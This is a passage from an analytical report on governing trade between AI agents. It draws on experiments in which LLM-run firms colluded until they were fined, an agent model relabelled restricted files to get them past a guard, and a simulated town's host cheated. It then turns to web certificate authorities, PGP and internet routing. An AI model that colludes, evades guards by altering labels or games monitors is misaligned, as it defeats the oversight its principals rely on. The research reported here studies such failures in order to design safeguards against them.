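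The experiment copies a market from an earlier study by Lin and colleagues, in which firms can earn more by dividing the market than by competing. The price of each product is 100 − Q/2, where Q is its total output. Each firm can make one product for 40 per unit and the other for 50. If they compete, the standard prediction is that the cheaper producer of each product makes about 46.7 units and the other makes 26.7. The price is then 63.3, and each firm earns about 1,444 per round. If each firm makes only its cheaper product, it sells 60 units at 70 and earns 1,800 per round, about 356 more than under competition.

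A program with no language model checked the public figures for signs of collusion. It first warned a firm, then fined it 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, and as a last resort suspended it from the market for a few rounds. The rules were in a public file that stayed the same throughout a run, and the program logged every decision.

A purely self-interested firm should stop colluding if

p × S ≥ G,

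where p is the chance of a penalty, S is its size and G is the gain from collusion. In Lin and colleagues' market, a 35% fine on a profit of 1,800 is 630, so it deters a firm that expects to pay it at least 56% of the time. A 75% fine is enough if the chance is at least 26%.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared this arbiter with two alternatives, one with no rules and one with a ban on collusion written into the firms' prompts. They ran each arrangement 90 times, using three models alone and in pairs.

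| | No rules | Written ban only | Public rules with sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe collusion | 50% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |

The sanctions reduced collusion for all six combinations of models. The written ban made no reliable difference, and firms run by GPT-5 Mini colluded more when the ban was in place than when it wasn't.

The arbiter intervened in 81 of the 90 runs, though, issuing 303 warnings and 427 fines. In Milgrom and colleagues' model, the judge never has a case to decide when traders are honest. The firms in these runs apparently had to be penalized before they changed their behavior, which would be a problem if a single violation could do serious harm.

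It is also uncertain how much customers gained. The program looked for specialisation and concentrated market shares, and the researchers measured collusion by the same two signs, so a firm could learn to avoid them while still keeping its output low and prices high. Total profits fell by 16%, but some of that fall may be the fines themselves. The firms also received a notice each round with their status and advice on how to recover it, so the experiment does not separate the effect of the fines from that of the feedback.

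### A written rule that worked

A written rule did much better in *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (Abdullah X, 2026), the first study from the POLIS research programme. In the study, a planning agent at one organisation holds a restricted file and needs a specialist to work on it. It can use a specialist inside the organisation or send the file to a better one at another organisation, but the rules forbid sending it out without approval. In some scenarios, the agent may also send the file after removing the sensitive material.

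The study compared six arrangements on 96 scenarios with four models, which makes 384 episodes for each arrangement.

| Arrangement | Episodes with a violation, out of 384 |
|---|---|
| No rule | 46 |
| Short written rule | 27 |
| Detailed written rule | 0 |
| Detailed written rule, plus the file's original permissions | 7 |
| Guard that checks the file's current label | 22 |
| Guard that checks the file's original restrictions | 0 |

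Under the detailed rule, summarising, translating or relabelling a file did not lift its restrictions, and an agent that needed outside help had to ask for approval. Nothing enforced the rule, but the agents never tried to break it.

The two studies used different models, but the differences between their tasks probably matter more. It is clear whether a file has been sent to the other organisation, but collusion is a matter of degree, and a firm may not see its own specialisation as a breach. Agents also gave up less by obeying the rule in the file task. Sending the file with approval earned 9 points instead of the 10 for sending it without permission, while a firm that competes in Lin and colleagues' market gives up about 20% of its profit in every round. And each POLIS episode had a single planning model that could take at most six actions, so there was no rival whose behaviour made a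 violation more attractive over time. A written rule seems most likely to work when the agent can tell exactly what the rule forbids and has a permitted alternative that earns nearly as much.

A record of 0 in 384 is also consistent with a true rate of up to about 1%. At that rate, a million transfers would include almost 10,000 violations. Another organisation also cannot see what is in an agent's prompt, so it would have to trust the principal's claim that the rule was there.

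The two guards were programs that blocked forbidden actions. One checked the file's current label, and it failed because an agent could change the label and then get the file past the guard. All 22 violations happened this way, 18 of them with the DeepSeek model. The other guard used a record that the agent could not alter. It blocked attempts in 51 episodes, and in 44 of these the agent then finished the job by a permitted route. A hub that enforces rules is therefore only as reliable as the information it checks, and it can block one action without ending the whole deal.

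Publishing a precise limit can encourage agents to request the full amount even when they need less. In a separate POLIS experiment, four agents shared computing capacity and none could receive more than 30 units. When agents that needed less than 30 learned of the cap, the number asking for exactly 30 rose from 2 to 16 out of 256, even though they had instructions to maximise everyone's welfare. Adding a sentence that asked agents to request only what they needed reduced the number to 0. The effect is small, but firms could similarly learn from a public rulebook of thresholds how much collusion they can get away with.

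### A host that cheats

The hub was honest in all of these experiments. *Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) tested a dishonest one. It simulated a town of ten agents that could work, talk and vote, but could also punch, intimidate and rob one another and set fire to buildings. The town imitated Emergence World, an earlier simulation in which a town of ten Grok agents became violent and all of them died within four days. The agents in the new town also ran on Grok models. One agent, Anchor, had the instruction to "manufacture productive conflict" in its profile, and it committed most of the crimes.

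In the first three studies, an honest program ran the town. When it blocked criminal actions, there were no crimes. Punishing crimes afterward worked badly. In the third study, Anchor received 54 of the 57 sanctions, and a punished agent typically committed its next crime within a simulated hour.

The deterrence condition helps explain this. An intimidation earned 80 points of influence, and a proven report took 210 from the offender. Agents reported only about a third of crimes, so the expected penalty was about 69 points, less than the gain, even when every report of a real crime led to a conviction. A larger penalty might not have stopped Anchor, because it reasoned that being reported added to the conflict it was supposed to create. The firms in Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, sought profit, so fines gave them a reason to change.

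For the fourth study, the researchers divided the ten agents among three organisations, A, B and C. Anchor belonged to C. In the central version, C hosted the town's rules. It ran the software that blocked crimes, kept the only log, and judged every report against that log. In the other version, the organisations used a shared record, a log of signed actions that each of them held and checked for itself. An action proposed by one organisation took effect only if the other two accepted it. A report succeeded only if both organisations other than the accused's confirmed the crime in their own copies of the log.

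Each version ran five times with C honest and five times with C cheating, which makes 20 runs of two simulated days. The cheating had three parts:

- C did not block crimes by its own agents.
- C deleted those crimes from its log.
- Every four hours, C filed a false report against an agent from A or B.

| Arrangement | Crimes | Blocked attempts | False reports upheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central host, honest | 0 | 69 | none filed |
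| Central host, cheating | 71 | 6 | 55 of 55 |
| Shared record, C honest | 0 | 88 | none filed |
| Shared record, C cheating | 0 | 129 | 0 of 55 |

The honest host prevented crime as well as the shared record did. The cheating host let Anchor commit 71 crimes and upheld none of the 42 genuine complaints. It punished an innocent agent for every one of its 55 false reports. Anchor committed 39 of its crimes against members of its own organisation, C, and they filed 15 of the complaints. A captured hub may protect its operator's interests, or one favoured agent, without helping the rest of that operator's side.

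Although the host ignored them, the agents of A and B kept reporting crimes, filing 3 complaints on the first day and 24 on the second. They did not strike back, and nobody proposed expelling any of C's agents. Hyland-Wood and colleagues had expected the agents of A and B to stop reporting or to retaliate.

This is worrying, because losing customers is one of the main things that should deter a hub from cheating. But the fraud was hard for the agents to notice. According to their prompts, the town blocked crimes and the record would prove any crime they reported, but neither was true with a cheating host. They also had only two days to find this out. Agents whose principals told them to look out for a biased host might react quite differently.

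### How much the zeros prove

No crimes occurred under the shared record because its rules prevented them. C could not approve its own agents' actions, and A and B refused all 79 criminal actions that C had let through. Hyland-Wood and colleagues acknowledge this and treat these outcomes as checks that the experiment worked. The only open question in the study was how the agents would respond. The absence of crimes shows that the software worked as designed in 10 runs, which is useful to know but much weaker than evidence that the design survives attack.

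The researchers scripted the host to delete every crime by its own side and convict on every false charge. A real host would probably cheat more subtly. It might rank its own goods slightly higher or decide only the close cases in its own favour, and no version of the experiment tested this kind of bias. The agents also could not attack the record's software.

Only one organisation cheated, and the shared record depended on the other two being honest. If B had helped C, A could still have blocked crimes against its agents, but B and C together could have confirmed a false report against A. If there had been only A and C, C alone could have confirmed its own accusation. The signatures offer some protection, since C could not produce an entry signed by A's agent if an outsider asked for one, but that outsider would be acting as an arbiter.

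The town also had a neutral program that counted the approvals and carried out the actions, so an agent could not throw a punch that the others had refused. In a real market, a seller can keep a buyer's money regardless of what is in anyone's copy of the record, unless someone else controls the money.

The biggest practical problem is that every organisation has a veto. C could have stopped A and B by refusing every action their agents proposed, but the script did not include this, so the experiment never tested obstruction. Honest organisations can also block actions by being offline, and this happens more often when there are many of them. Suppose each organisation is offline 1% of the time, independently. With three organisations, an action needs two approvals and gets both about 98% of the time. With 100 organisations, it needs 99 approvals, and the chance of getting them all is 0.99⁹⁹,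 or 37%. Requiring only a majority to approve would almost remove this problem, but a dishonest majority could then approve crimes against everyone else.

The study also compares a poorly protected hub with a well-protected alternative. C competed with the parties it judged, held the only log and heard no appeals. A host with no agents of its own might have had less reason to cheat, and one that gave every party a signed copy of each entry could not have deleted records of crimes unnoticed. The experiment included neither kind of host. It is good evidence against letting one competitor run and judge the whole system, but not against hubs in general.

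The researchers had a personal interest in the result, because two of them designed the underlying protocol and all three designed its rule system. They registered their plans in advance and published the code and every run, so others can check whether they reported the results fairly. These steps don't address possible bias in what they chose to compare.

### Neither a hub nor a set of bilateral agreements

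*CoordX Types* (Hyland-Wood, Ewin and Robinson, 2026) explains how the record can work without a keeper. Each entry carries its author's signature and a link to the entry it follows. A short document called a type contains the rules, such as who may add an entry and where. The record identifies this document by a digest, a code calculated from its exact text. Changing even a word of the rules produces a different type with a different digest, so no one can change the terms for parties that have already joined.

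Each party then applies the rules to its own copy. Suppose a document needs approval from three people in a fixed order. If the third tries to sign before the second, every party's software can detect this from the earlier entries and reject the signature. Parties with the same entries always get the same result, because the rules cannot depend on the time, the order in which entries arrived or anything else outside the record.

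Each party keeps its own copy of the log, so the others still have theirs if one party's computer fails. The parties do not rely on any one body to keep the log or decide whether an entry is valid, so this arrangement is not a hub. It also differs from a set of bilateral agreements, because the same terms bind everyone who joins and a party can check dealings between two others. In the town experiment, a party could even block them. Under a bilateral agreement, A would have no say in what B and C do to each other.

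A shared record works best for monitoring. It also covers the simplest part of judgment, which is whether an action followed a precise rule, but other disputes still need an arbiter. For example, if a seller promises the same server to two buyers at the same moment, neither promise comes after the other in the record, so both can count as valid. The rules can label the server as sold twice, but they don't determine which buyer gets it, even though both buyers have excellent evidence.

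Checking a message against the rules also doesn't show whether it is misleading, so the saboteurs' accusations in Ng and Shen's market would have entered a shared record as valid. Privacy is also hard to protect because every party holds a copy of every entry. Encryption can hide an entry's contents from some parties, but those parties then can't fully check it.

Hubs can also return through the supporting services. *From Conversations to Commitments* (2026) examines a different shared-record design, built on the AT Protocol, for agents that deal with businesses. Each account keeps its own signed records, and services called relays collect them and pass them on. A signature shows which account made an entry but not whether the account has authority to act for a company, so somebody still has to vouch for that. The operator of a relay also chooses which accounts' records to collect. If a popular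 relay leaves out an agent, the agent would still have its own signed records, but many potential partners might never see them.

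## The record of web certificates: many hubs, each able to vouch for anyone

Since the 1990s, the web has relied on certificate authorities, companies and nonprofits that act as hubs by vouching for the identity of websites. They allow a browser opening a secure page to check that the server belongs to the site in the address bar, often without any earlier contact between the two.

A site's operator first generates a key pair, which is two linked numbers. The operator keeps the private key secret and uses it to produce signatures that anyone can check, but not forge, with the public key. A server can therefore prove that it holds a particular private key. But an impostor can generate a key pair too, so the browser also has to find out whose key it is.

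A certificate authority checks that the applicant controls the domain, for example by asking for a particular file to appear on the site, and then signs a certificate, a short document that links the domain name to the applicant's public key. Every browser relies on a root list of trust anchors, which are keys it accepts without further proof. Authorities mostly keep these root keys offline and use them to approve intermediate keys, which sign the certificates of ordinary sites. The browser follows the signatures from the site's certificate back to a root on its list, and shows a warning if it can't.

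A site needs a certificate from only one authority for billions of browsers to recognise it. But in the basic design, any authority on the browsers' list can sign a certificate for any domain. So even if a bank chooses a careful authority, its customers' passwords can be stolen because another authority was careless. The web is therefore a real example of the earlier calculation, in which 100 fairly reliable hubs had a 9.5% chance each year that at least one would be compromised.

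Most of these hubs have very few customers. The security blog Unmitigated Risk listed each authority's share of unexpired certificates in September 2025. The Internet Security Research Group (ISRG), the nonprofit that runs Let's Encrypt, had 46.5%, DigiCert 22.2%, Sectigo 11.9%, Google 8.9%, GoDaddy 5.8% and Microsoft 3.5%. The rest together had just over 1%. One of them, the Croatian authority Fina, had about 201 live certificates, but software that trusts Fina would accept its certificate for any site as readily as one from DigiCert.

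Domain owners can publish a list of the authorities allowed to issue their certificates, and since 2017 authorities have had to check it before issuing one. This prevents some honest mistakes, but a hacked or dishonest authority can ignore the list.

### DigiNotar

DigiNotar was a Dutch company that issued certificates for websites, electronic signatures and government services. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), a report by the security firm Fox-IT, traces how an intruder took over its systems. The intruder got into DigiNotar's public web servers on 17 June 2011, reached the network that held the signing servers on 1 July, and issued the first false certificate on 10 July. The investigators identified 531 false certificates. There may have been more, because the intruder had tampered with the logs, which DigiNotar kept on the compromised servers.

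DigiNotar's staff noticed the intrusion on 19 July, when they repaired an automatic test and it found certificates that did not match the company's records. They revoked the ones they knew about, believed they had contained the intrusion, and did not make it public. But they had missed a certificate for Google's sites, and in August somebody used it to intercept traffic to Google from about 300,000 internet addresses, 95% of them in Iran. The interception probably exposed the victims' emails and passwords.

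The standard safeguard failed. When browsers checked the certificate's validity with DigiNotar's server, it returned "good" more than 650,000 times. DigiNotar had no record of issuing the certificate, but its server followed the normal practice of the time and returned "good" for any serial number it did not recognise.

A private arrangement exposed the attack. Google had built extra checks for its own sites into Chrome, so Chrome rejected the certificate even though DigiNotar was on the root list. On 28 August a Gmail user posted the resulting warning on a Google support forum. Google later let any site set up a similar check in Chrome, known as pinning, but dropped the feature because a site that made a mistake could lock out its own visitors.

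Browser makers then removed DigiNotar from their lists, which also hurt its honest customers. The intruder could have made false certificates that looked identical to genuine ones, so nobody could rely on any certificate from the affected systems, and lawyers, notaries and ministries had to replace theirs. A court declared the company bankrupt on 20 September, but its government certificates were not revoked until 28 September, and most of its other public certificates not until 1 November. The Dutch tax administration kept using some after that, with extra precautions. Even a small hub can be hard to switch off quickly if its users have no replacement ready.

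### Did size buy leniency?

Symantec was one of the largest certificate authorities and owned brands such as VeriSign, Thawte and GeoTrust. In January 2017, a public post drew attention to certificates that Symantec had issued in breach of industry rules. An investigation then found that Symantec had let several other organisations issue certificates without proper oversight, and had known for some time about security problems at those organisations. *Chrome’s Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (Google, 2017) set out the stages in which Chrome would stop trusting Symantec's certificates. The process ended in October 2018, 21 months after the post.

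Entrust was a smaller authority with a long list of lesser failures. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024) described six years of broken rules and unmet promises to improve. The following year, Chrome dropped Chunghwa Telecom of Taiwan and Netlock of Hungary over what SecurityWeek's *Chrome to Distrust Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock Certificates* (2025) summarised as patterns of concerning behaviour. In 2026, Chrome phased out Firmaprofesional, a small Spanish authority, for breaking a rule about how authorities organise their keys.

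| Authority | Chrome's decision | Last day for new certificates | Certificates already issued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symantec | End of July 2017 | 1 December 2017 | Lost trust in stages by October 2018 |
| Entrust | 27 June 2024 | 11 November 2024 | Kept trust until they expired |
| Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock | 30 May 2025 | 31 July 2025 | Kept trust until they expired |
| Firmaprofesional | 10 July 2026 | 30 September 2026 | Keep trust until they expire |

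Symantec had about four months' notice before Chrome stopped accepting its new certificates, and Entrust had four and a half. Symantec's customers were worse off because many had to replace certificates that had not expired. In 2024 Chrome could rely on the dates in public logs, which an authority cannot fake, so it rejected new Entrust certificates and kept accepting the old ones.

The changes to the Symantec plan are better evidence of leniency. According to the SANS Internet Storm Center, Google's first proposal was to start rejecting the oldest certificates in June 2017. After a long public debate, the final plan delayed this until April 2018. This was probably in large part because Symantec had so many customers. The smaller authorities also got only two to three months' notice, less than Entrust, but their offences were different, and there are too few decisions to separate the effect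 of size from that of seriousness.

Equal treatment can also favour large authorities. Since June 2026, Chrome has required that a root key used for websites serve no other purpose. This affected DigiCert too. It told customers in *Google Chrome Root Removal* that Chrome would drop three of its roots on 1 July, but it had other roots to move those customers to. Firmaprofesional (2026) admitted that it had not answered several of Chrome's messages and had no plan ready in time. It chose not to seek a replacement root, and now issues its customers' website certificates through DigiCert.

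Other removals have had similar results. Symantec sold its certificate business to DigiCert, and Mozilla's *Upcoming April 2026 NSS Root Store Changes* lists Entrust's old roots under Sectigo. Punishing bad hubs has therefore helped to concentrate the market, and the remaining hubs are harder to punish. No browser maker has had to consider removing ISRG. Removing it abruptly would invalidate almost half of all certificates, so a threat to do so is barely credible.

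Browser makers act much faster when attackers can obtain a signing key. On 17 October 2026, a researcher who goes by Wayne reported that eight intermediate keys at the Indian authority eMudhra were guessable. A private key of this type should be a random number more than 100 digits long, but each of these was smaller than 256 (Markovic, 2026, *eMudhra security blunder left trusted CA signing keys exposed to anyone*). Helme found that one of them was the number 4 (2026, *Eight Bits of Trust; eMudhra's CA keys cracked in milliseconds*). Anyone could have used the keys to impersonate any website.

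Chrome and Firefox blocked the keys on the day of the report. Chrome later stopped accepting new certificates under eMudhra's other root as well. The company had not convincingly shown that the problem went no further, according to the Chrome Root Program's *Upcoming change for eMudhra CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store* (2026). eMudhra estimated that customers would have to replace about 30,000 certificates, and announced that it was leaving the certificate business. *Indian tech company eMudhra announces withdrawal from certificate business after security incident* (Greig, 2026) describes eMudhra as one of the few Indian authorities that major browsers trusted.

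eMudhra had generated the keys in April 2025. The following month Sectigo, the third-largest authority, cross-signed all eight, which means that it added its own signature vouching for them. A hub that vouches for other hubs can pass on a weakness that it did not create.

### Certificate Transparency

The DigiNotar attack prompted the creation of Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs that makes false certificates easier to find. It works as follows:

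1. Before issuing a certificate, the authority sends a near-final version to several logs, which different organisations run.
2. Each log returns a signed timestamp. This is a promise to publish the certificate within a fixed time, usually 24 hours.
3. The authority puts the timestamps in the certificate and gives it to the site.
4. Each log adds the certificate to its published list.
5. When a visitor arrives, the browser checks for timestamps from at least two logs, and rejects the certificate if they are missing.
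6. Domain owners, or monitoring services that they hire, search the logs for certificates they did not request.

The logs use a structure called a Merkle tree, which lets outsiders check that nobody has removed or changed an entry. Suppose a log contains four certificates, A, B, C and D. Its software calculates a short code, called a digest, from each one. It then calculates one digest from A's and B's digests, another from C's and D's, and a final digest, called the root, from those two. The operator signs and publishes the root.

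To prove that B is in the log, the operator supplies A's code and the combined code for C and D. Anyone can then recalculate the root from B and compare it with the published one. Each doubling of the log adds one code to the proof, so the proof for a log of a billion certificates contains about 30 codes. A similar proof shows that today's log contains all of yesterday's certificates in the same order. An operator could still show different versions of the log to different people, but they would discover this if they compared roots.

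Certificate Transparency does not prevent anyone from issuing a false certificate. A log accepts any certificate with a valid signature from a recognised authority, whether or not the domain's owner agreed to it, and the certificate works as soon as it has its timestamps. An attacker who needs only an hour can finish before anyone reads the log. But a public log keeps the evidence permanently, so an authority whose false certificates appear there risks its whole business.

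False certificates can also sit in a public log for months without the domain's owner noticing. Between February 2024 and August 2025, Fina issued twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1, an address that belongs to the internet company Cloudflare and that millions of devices use to look up websites. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) reported that Fina had apparently issued them for internal tests and that there was no evidence of misuse. Fina revoked five of them within about half an hour, but the other seven lasted between 9 and 102 days.

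All twelve certificates were in public logs. Cloudflare runs such a log and sells a monitoring service, but it missed every one. Its system did not send alerts for certificates that covered numerical addresses, and the company had switched off alerts for some of its own domains because its staff had too many to review by hand. After outsiders discussed the certificates publicly in September 2025, Cloudflare's staff also misjudged the first two reports they received. If a company this expert can overlook certificates for one of its best-known addresses, a small firm with a few agents will probably not check the logs at all.

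The discovery was also lucky. Chrome, Apple and Mozilla did not trust Fina, but Microsoft did. Most software that looks up website addresses does not require timestamps, so Fina could have kept the certificates out of the logs without affecting that software.

The eMudhra certificates were public for about 18 months too, according to iTnews' *eMudhra fiasco widens*. Anyone who tried 256 numbers against them would have found the private keys. Public logs make such a test possible, but only if someone thinks to run it.

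Chrome plans to begin supporting Merkle Tree Certificates, a new format designed to withstand quantum computers, in early 2027. In this format, proof that the certificate is in a log replaces the usual signature, so an authority cannot issue a working certificate without logging it.

### Who decides who may vouch

Browser makers decide which authorities their browsers trust to issue certificates to sites. Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla each run a root programme, a team that maintains the root list and sets conditions for staying on it. Browser makers and authorities set common rules by vote in an industry body, the CA/Browser Forum.

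Browser makers have more power than certificate authorities. In 2019, authorities in the Forum voted down a proposal to cap the life of a certificate at about one year. Apple then announced that from September 2020 its Safari browser would reject new certificates valid for more than 398 days. Authorities had to comply, since few sites would buy a certificate that did not work on an iPhone.

Chrome makes many rules on its own. *Chrome's March 2027 certificate change puts some website operators on a deadline* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that from 15 March 2027 Chrome will reject authority keys that use P-256, a common type of cryptography. From September 2027, it will allow each authority only two active roots, according to DigiCert. Authorities also need Chrome's permission before they extend trust to another organisation. The Japanese authority SECOM had to file an incident report after doing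 this without permission.

Each authority can vouch for any site, but any major browser maker can veto an authority. A site needs a certificate that works in every popular browser, so the strictest root programme effectively sets the standard. This largely stops dishonest applicants from seeking out a lenient hub, but it does not protect software that uses a more lenient list of trusted authorities, as Microsoft's acceptance of Fina shows.

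The arrangement also gives browser makers a great deal of power with few formal checks. Google decides which authorities Chrome accepts and also runs the fourth-largest authority, so it can gain customers when it removes a competitor. It judges parties it competes with, as did the cheating host in Hyland-Wood and colleagues' town experiment. Nothing in these cases suggests that Google removed any authority to gain customers. It published its grounds each time, and Apple and Mozilla also cut off Entrust, within three weeks of Chrome's date. Companies can also override Chrome's decisions on their own networks. But an authority that disagrees with a root programme cannot appeal to an independent body.

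### Revocation, shorter lifetimes and better checks

An authority that finds a bad certificate is supposed to revoke it. Browsers can check for revocation by downloading the authority's list of revoked certificates or by querying its server about a particular one. Neither method has worked well. The lists grew long, and queries reveal to the authority which sites a person visits. The server may also fail to reply. Most browsers then connect anyway, because refusing would let one authority's outage block every site it serves. But an attacker who can intercept a connection can usually block the reply too, so the check is least reliable during an attack. Browser makers put availability ahead of integrity, and most users would probably have left a browser that did the opposite.

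Chrome and Firefox now mostly rely on lists that Google and Mozilla compile and send out. In the eMudhra case, Chrome's list protected users without an update or restart, according to Google's *Protecting Chrome and Android Users from Compromised eMudhra Intermediate CA Certificates* (2026). Dennis Jackson of Mozilla, whom Markovic quotes, was more concerned about other devices and applications, many of which have no reliable way to learn that a certificate is no longer valid.

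Revocation is also hard on customers who did nothing wrong. In July 2024, The Hacker News reported that DigiCert would revoke more than 83,000 certificates within 24 hours because it had made a mistake in checking that customers controlled their domains.

The alternative is to make certificates expire sooner. In April 2025, the CA/Browser Forum approved a proposal from Apple to cut the maximum lifetime from 398 days to 200 in March 2026, 100 in March 2027 and 47 in March 2029. If a site's private key leaks at a random point in the certificate's life, the thief can use it for half the lifetime on average, or 199 days under the old limit and 23.5 under the 47-day limit.

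Shorter lifetimes do not help when the authority's own key leaks, because the thief can keep making new certificates. They also make sites more dependent on their authority being available. A site that renews its certificate when a third of its life remains could survive an outage of about 130 days at its authority under the old limit, but only about 16 days under the new one. Credentials for AI agents could last for minutes. A stolen one would then be nearly worthless, but an hour-long outage at the issuer would stop every agent that depended on it.

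The Forum has also strengthened the check that authorities make before issuing a certificate, which is meant to confirm that the applicant controls the domain. An attacker can pass this check by diverting traffic on its way to the site, a technique known as route hijacking. Since September 2025, authorities have had to repeat the check from at least two distant network locations, rising to five in December 2026, and to refuse the certificate if more than one location disagrees. This works much like requiring signatures from two of three hubs, since an attacker has to divert traffic from several parts of the internet at once. But the locations all report to the same authority, so they provide no protection if the authority itself is hacked.

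### PGP's web of trust

Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a program for encrypting email, in 1991. PGP came to use the web of trust, a bilateral alternative to certificate authorities in which users vouch for one another. If Alice has met Bob and checked his passport, she signs his public key. Anyone who has Alice's key and trusts her judgement can then accept Bob's key. In GnuPG, a free program that works the same way, a key normally counts as valid if one fully trusted person or three partly trusted people have signed it.

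A careless signer can mislead only the people who rely on her, whereas DigiNotar endangered every user whose browser trusted it. But a chain of signatures becomes less reliable as it gets longer. If each of four people has a 95% chance of having checked the next key properly, the chance that all four did is 0.95⁴, or 81%. Users also have to judge how carefully their acquaintances check other people's identities, which is much harder than judging whether a key really belongs to a friend.

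PGP also needed effort from every user, who gained little until their friends had joined too, whereas a website's operator arranges its certificate once and visitors do nothing. Many people could not use PGP. In *Why Johnny Can't Encrypt* (1999), Whitten and Tygar gave 12 people 90 minutes to sign and encrypt a message with it, and most failed.

PGP's public directories also let anyone attach a signature to anyone's key, and nobody could delete one. In 2019, attackers attached about 150,000 signatures to the keys of two well-known developers, which could make GnuPG unusable for people who downloaded those keys. In response, GnuPG's developers made it ignore other people's signatures from the directories by default, which removed much of what the web of trust depended on. A shared record for agents will face similar attacks if anyone can add entries and nobody can remove them.

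The web of trust still works in some small communities. Debian, a volunteer project that maintains an operating system, requires new developers to have their keys signed by existing developers. This fits the enforcement models, in which groups whose members deal with each other repeatedly have little need for a hub. Messaging services for the general public, such as Signal and WhatsApp, distribute keys from a central server and let any two users compare a code to check that they received the right keys. Few people do this, but an operator that gave false keys to many users would risk being caught by those who do. Agents could compare codes every time with almost no effort, provided they had a separate channel for doing so.

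### What a certificate would do for an agent

An agent can use a certificate to prove that it holds the key for a particular domain, and at least one proposed directory, the Agent Name Service, builds on this. But a certificate contains no information about its holder's conduct. A fraudulent shop can get a genuine certificate for its own domain within minutes, without any error by the issuing authority. If the shop gets a bad reputation, its owner can register another domain for a few dollars and return as a newcomer.

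A certificate also does not establish what an agent may agree to. In Reid and colleagues' example, the purchasing agent that closed a deal above its corrected limit could have presented a valid certificate throughout. The seller would have needed a current statement from the agent's principal of what the agent was authorized to do, which certificate authorities do not check.

Web certificates also mainly prove a site's identity to its visitors, but when two agents trade, each needs proof of the other's identity. Certificates can work in both directions, but Ristić explains in *Web PKI Ditches TLS Client Authentication* that Chrome doesn't allow website roots to be used for other purposes, including certificates that identify visitors. Agents that deal as equals will therefore need other roots to identify each other, and somebody will have to decide which ones to trust.

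Judging by the web's experience, this will be the hardest part. Certificate authorities became safer largely because a few browser makers could impose rules on them and protect billions of people within hours. Many agents connect through ordinary programming libraries, which mostly do not check transparency logs or receive the browser makers' lists of blocked keys. Until the companies that supply agent software provide something similar, an agent may keep accepting a forged certificate long after its principal's browser starts rejecting it.

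## The record of internet routing: bilateral agreements, with a hub added later

The internet consists of tens of thousands of separate networks, called autonomous systems (ASes), and no central body decides how data travels between them. A provider, company or university runs each network under its own policies, and each network has an identifying number. According to the Internet Society (2026), there were 78,837 ASes in June 2026. They could form about 3.1 billion pairs, but a typical network deals directly with at most a few hundred others and reaches the rest through them.

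The web relied on hubs to vouch for sites from the start, but internet routing ran on agreements between pairs of networks for about two decades before it gained a hub. Routing is therefore a good test of how much such agreements can do without one.

Networks use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to tell each other which addresses they can reach. Suppose a university buys internet access from a provider, P, which is connected to another provider, Q.

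1. The university announces its block of addresses to P. The announcement includes a path, which so far contains only the university's number.
2. P adds its own number to the path and passes the announcement on to Q.
3. Q adds its number and passes the announcement on to its other neighbours, which do the same.
4. A network that hears of several routes to the same block picks one, first by its own preferences and then by the length of the path.
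5. Data for the university then travels along the path in the opposite direction.

If an address falls within two blocks, routers use the route for the smaller block. A router might have one route for a block of 65,536 addresses and another for 256 of those addresses. It will send data for the 256 along the second route, no matter who announced it.

Q has an agreement with P and knows that P is at the other end of the cable. But in basic BGP, Q's only evidence that the university announced anything is P's claim that it did.

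### Two kinds of deal

Neighbouring networks usually choose between two kinds of agreement. In a transit agreement, a customer pays a provider for a connection to the whole internet. In a peering agreement, two networks carry traffic between their own customers, usually for free. *Stable Internet Routing Without Global Coordination* (Gao and Rexford, 2001) describes how these agreements determine which routes a network passes on.

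| Where the network learned the route | To its customers | To its peers | To its providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| From a customer, or its own addresses | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| From a peer | Yes | No | No |
| From a provider | Yes | No | No |

The rules follow from who pays whom. A network that passed one provider's routes on to another would carry traffic between the two and pay both for it.

Each network also decides privately which routes it prefers, and with some combinations of preferences the routes never settle. Suppose networks 1 and 2 both sell transit to network 3, and each would rather reach 3 through the other than directly. Both start with the direct route. Each learns of the other's direct route and switches to sending traffic through the other. Each then learns that the other is now routing through it, so both return to their direct routes, and the cycle can start again.

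One solution would be a central registry that collects every network's policy and looks for conflicts. Gao and Rexford give three reasons to doubt that it would work. Many networks would not want to reveal their policies, checking them all is computationally hard (NP-complete), and policies that are compatible today may conflict after a link fails.

They prove that a simple rule is enough instead. Each network prefers routes through its customers to routes through its peers or providers. If every network does this, and no network is indirectly its own provider, the routes always settle, even after links or whole networks disappear. Networks already have a financial reason to follow the rule, since they do not have to pay customers to carry traffic.

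Internet routing is some of the best evidence for bilateral governance. Thousands of private deals can produce a stable global system because the behaviour that keeps it stable is also profitable for each network. But the proof of stability deals only with conflicting preferences and assumes that route announcements are true.

### Agreements without contracts

Most peering agreements are unwritten. The *2016 Survey of Internet Carrier Interconnection Agreements* (Woodcock and Frigino, 2016), conducted for Packet Clearing House, an organisation that supports internet infrastructure, analysed 1,935,822 agreements, with responses covering 10,794 networks in 148 countries. Only 1,347 of the agreements, or 0.07%, were written contracts, down from 0.49% in 2011. The rest were handshake agreements on commonly understood terms. Both sides had the same terms in 99.98% of all agreements. Where both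 parties responded to the survey, their answers matched in 98.7% of cases.

This fits the models of repeated dealings. Peers exchange traffic all day and either can disconnect the other, so neither has much need for a court. The terms of their agreements also leave little to dispute.

However, the survey makes individual handshake agreements look more common than they are. More than half of the pairs came from multilateral agreements, in which all the members of an internet exchange point agree to swap routes with one another. The largest such agreement, in Jakarta, had just over 1,000 members, which form more than 500,000 pairs even though each member joined only once. Many of the agreements counted are therefore standard terms at a shared exchange point. The survey was also voluntary, and it did not measure traffic, so an agreement between two tiny networks counted as much as one between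 two very large ones.

Woodcock and Frigino also describe how dominant carriers use their bargaining power to charge other networks for access to customers who can't be reached any other way. In the 1990s, some large carriers tried to form a cartel that would peer only with its own members. Smaller networks responded by peering with one another, and the market outside the cartel outgrew it. Bilateral agreements gave other networks a way around the large carriers, though they did not stop those carriers from trying to exploit their position.

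### What a neighbour repeats

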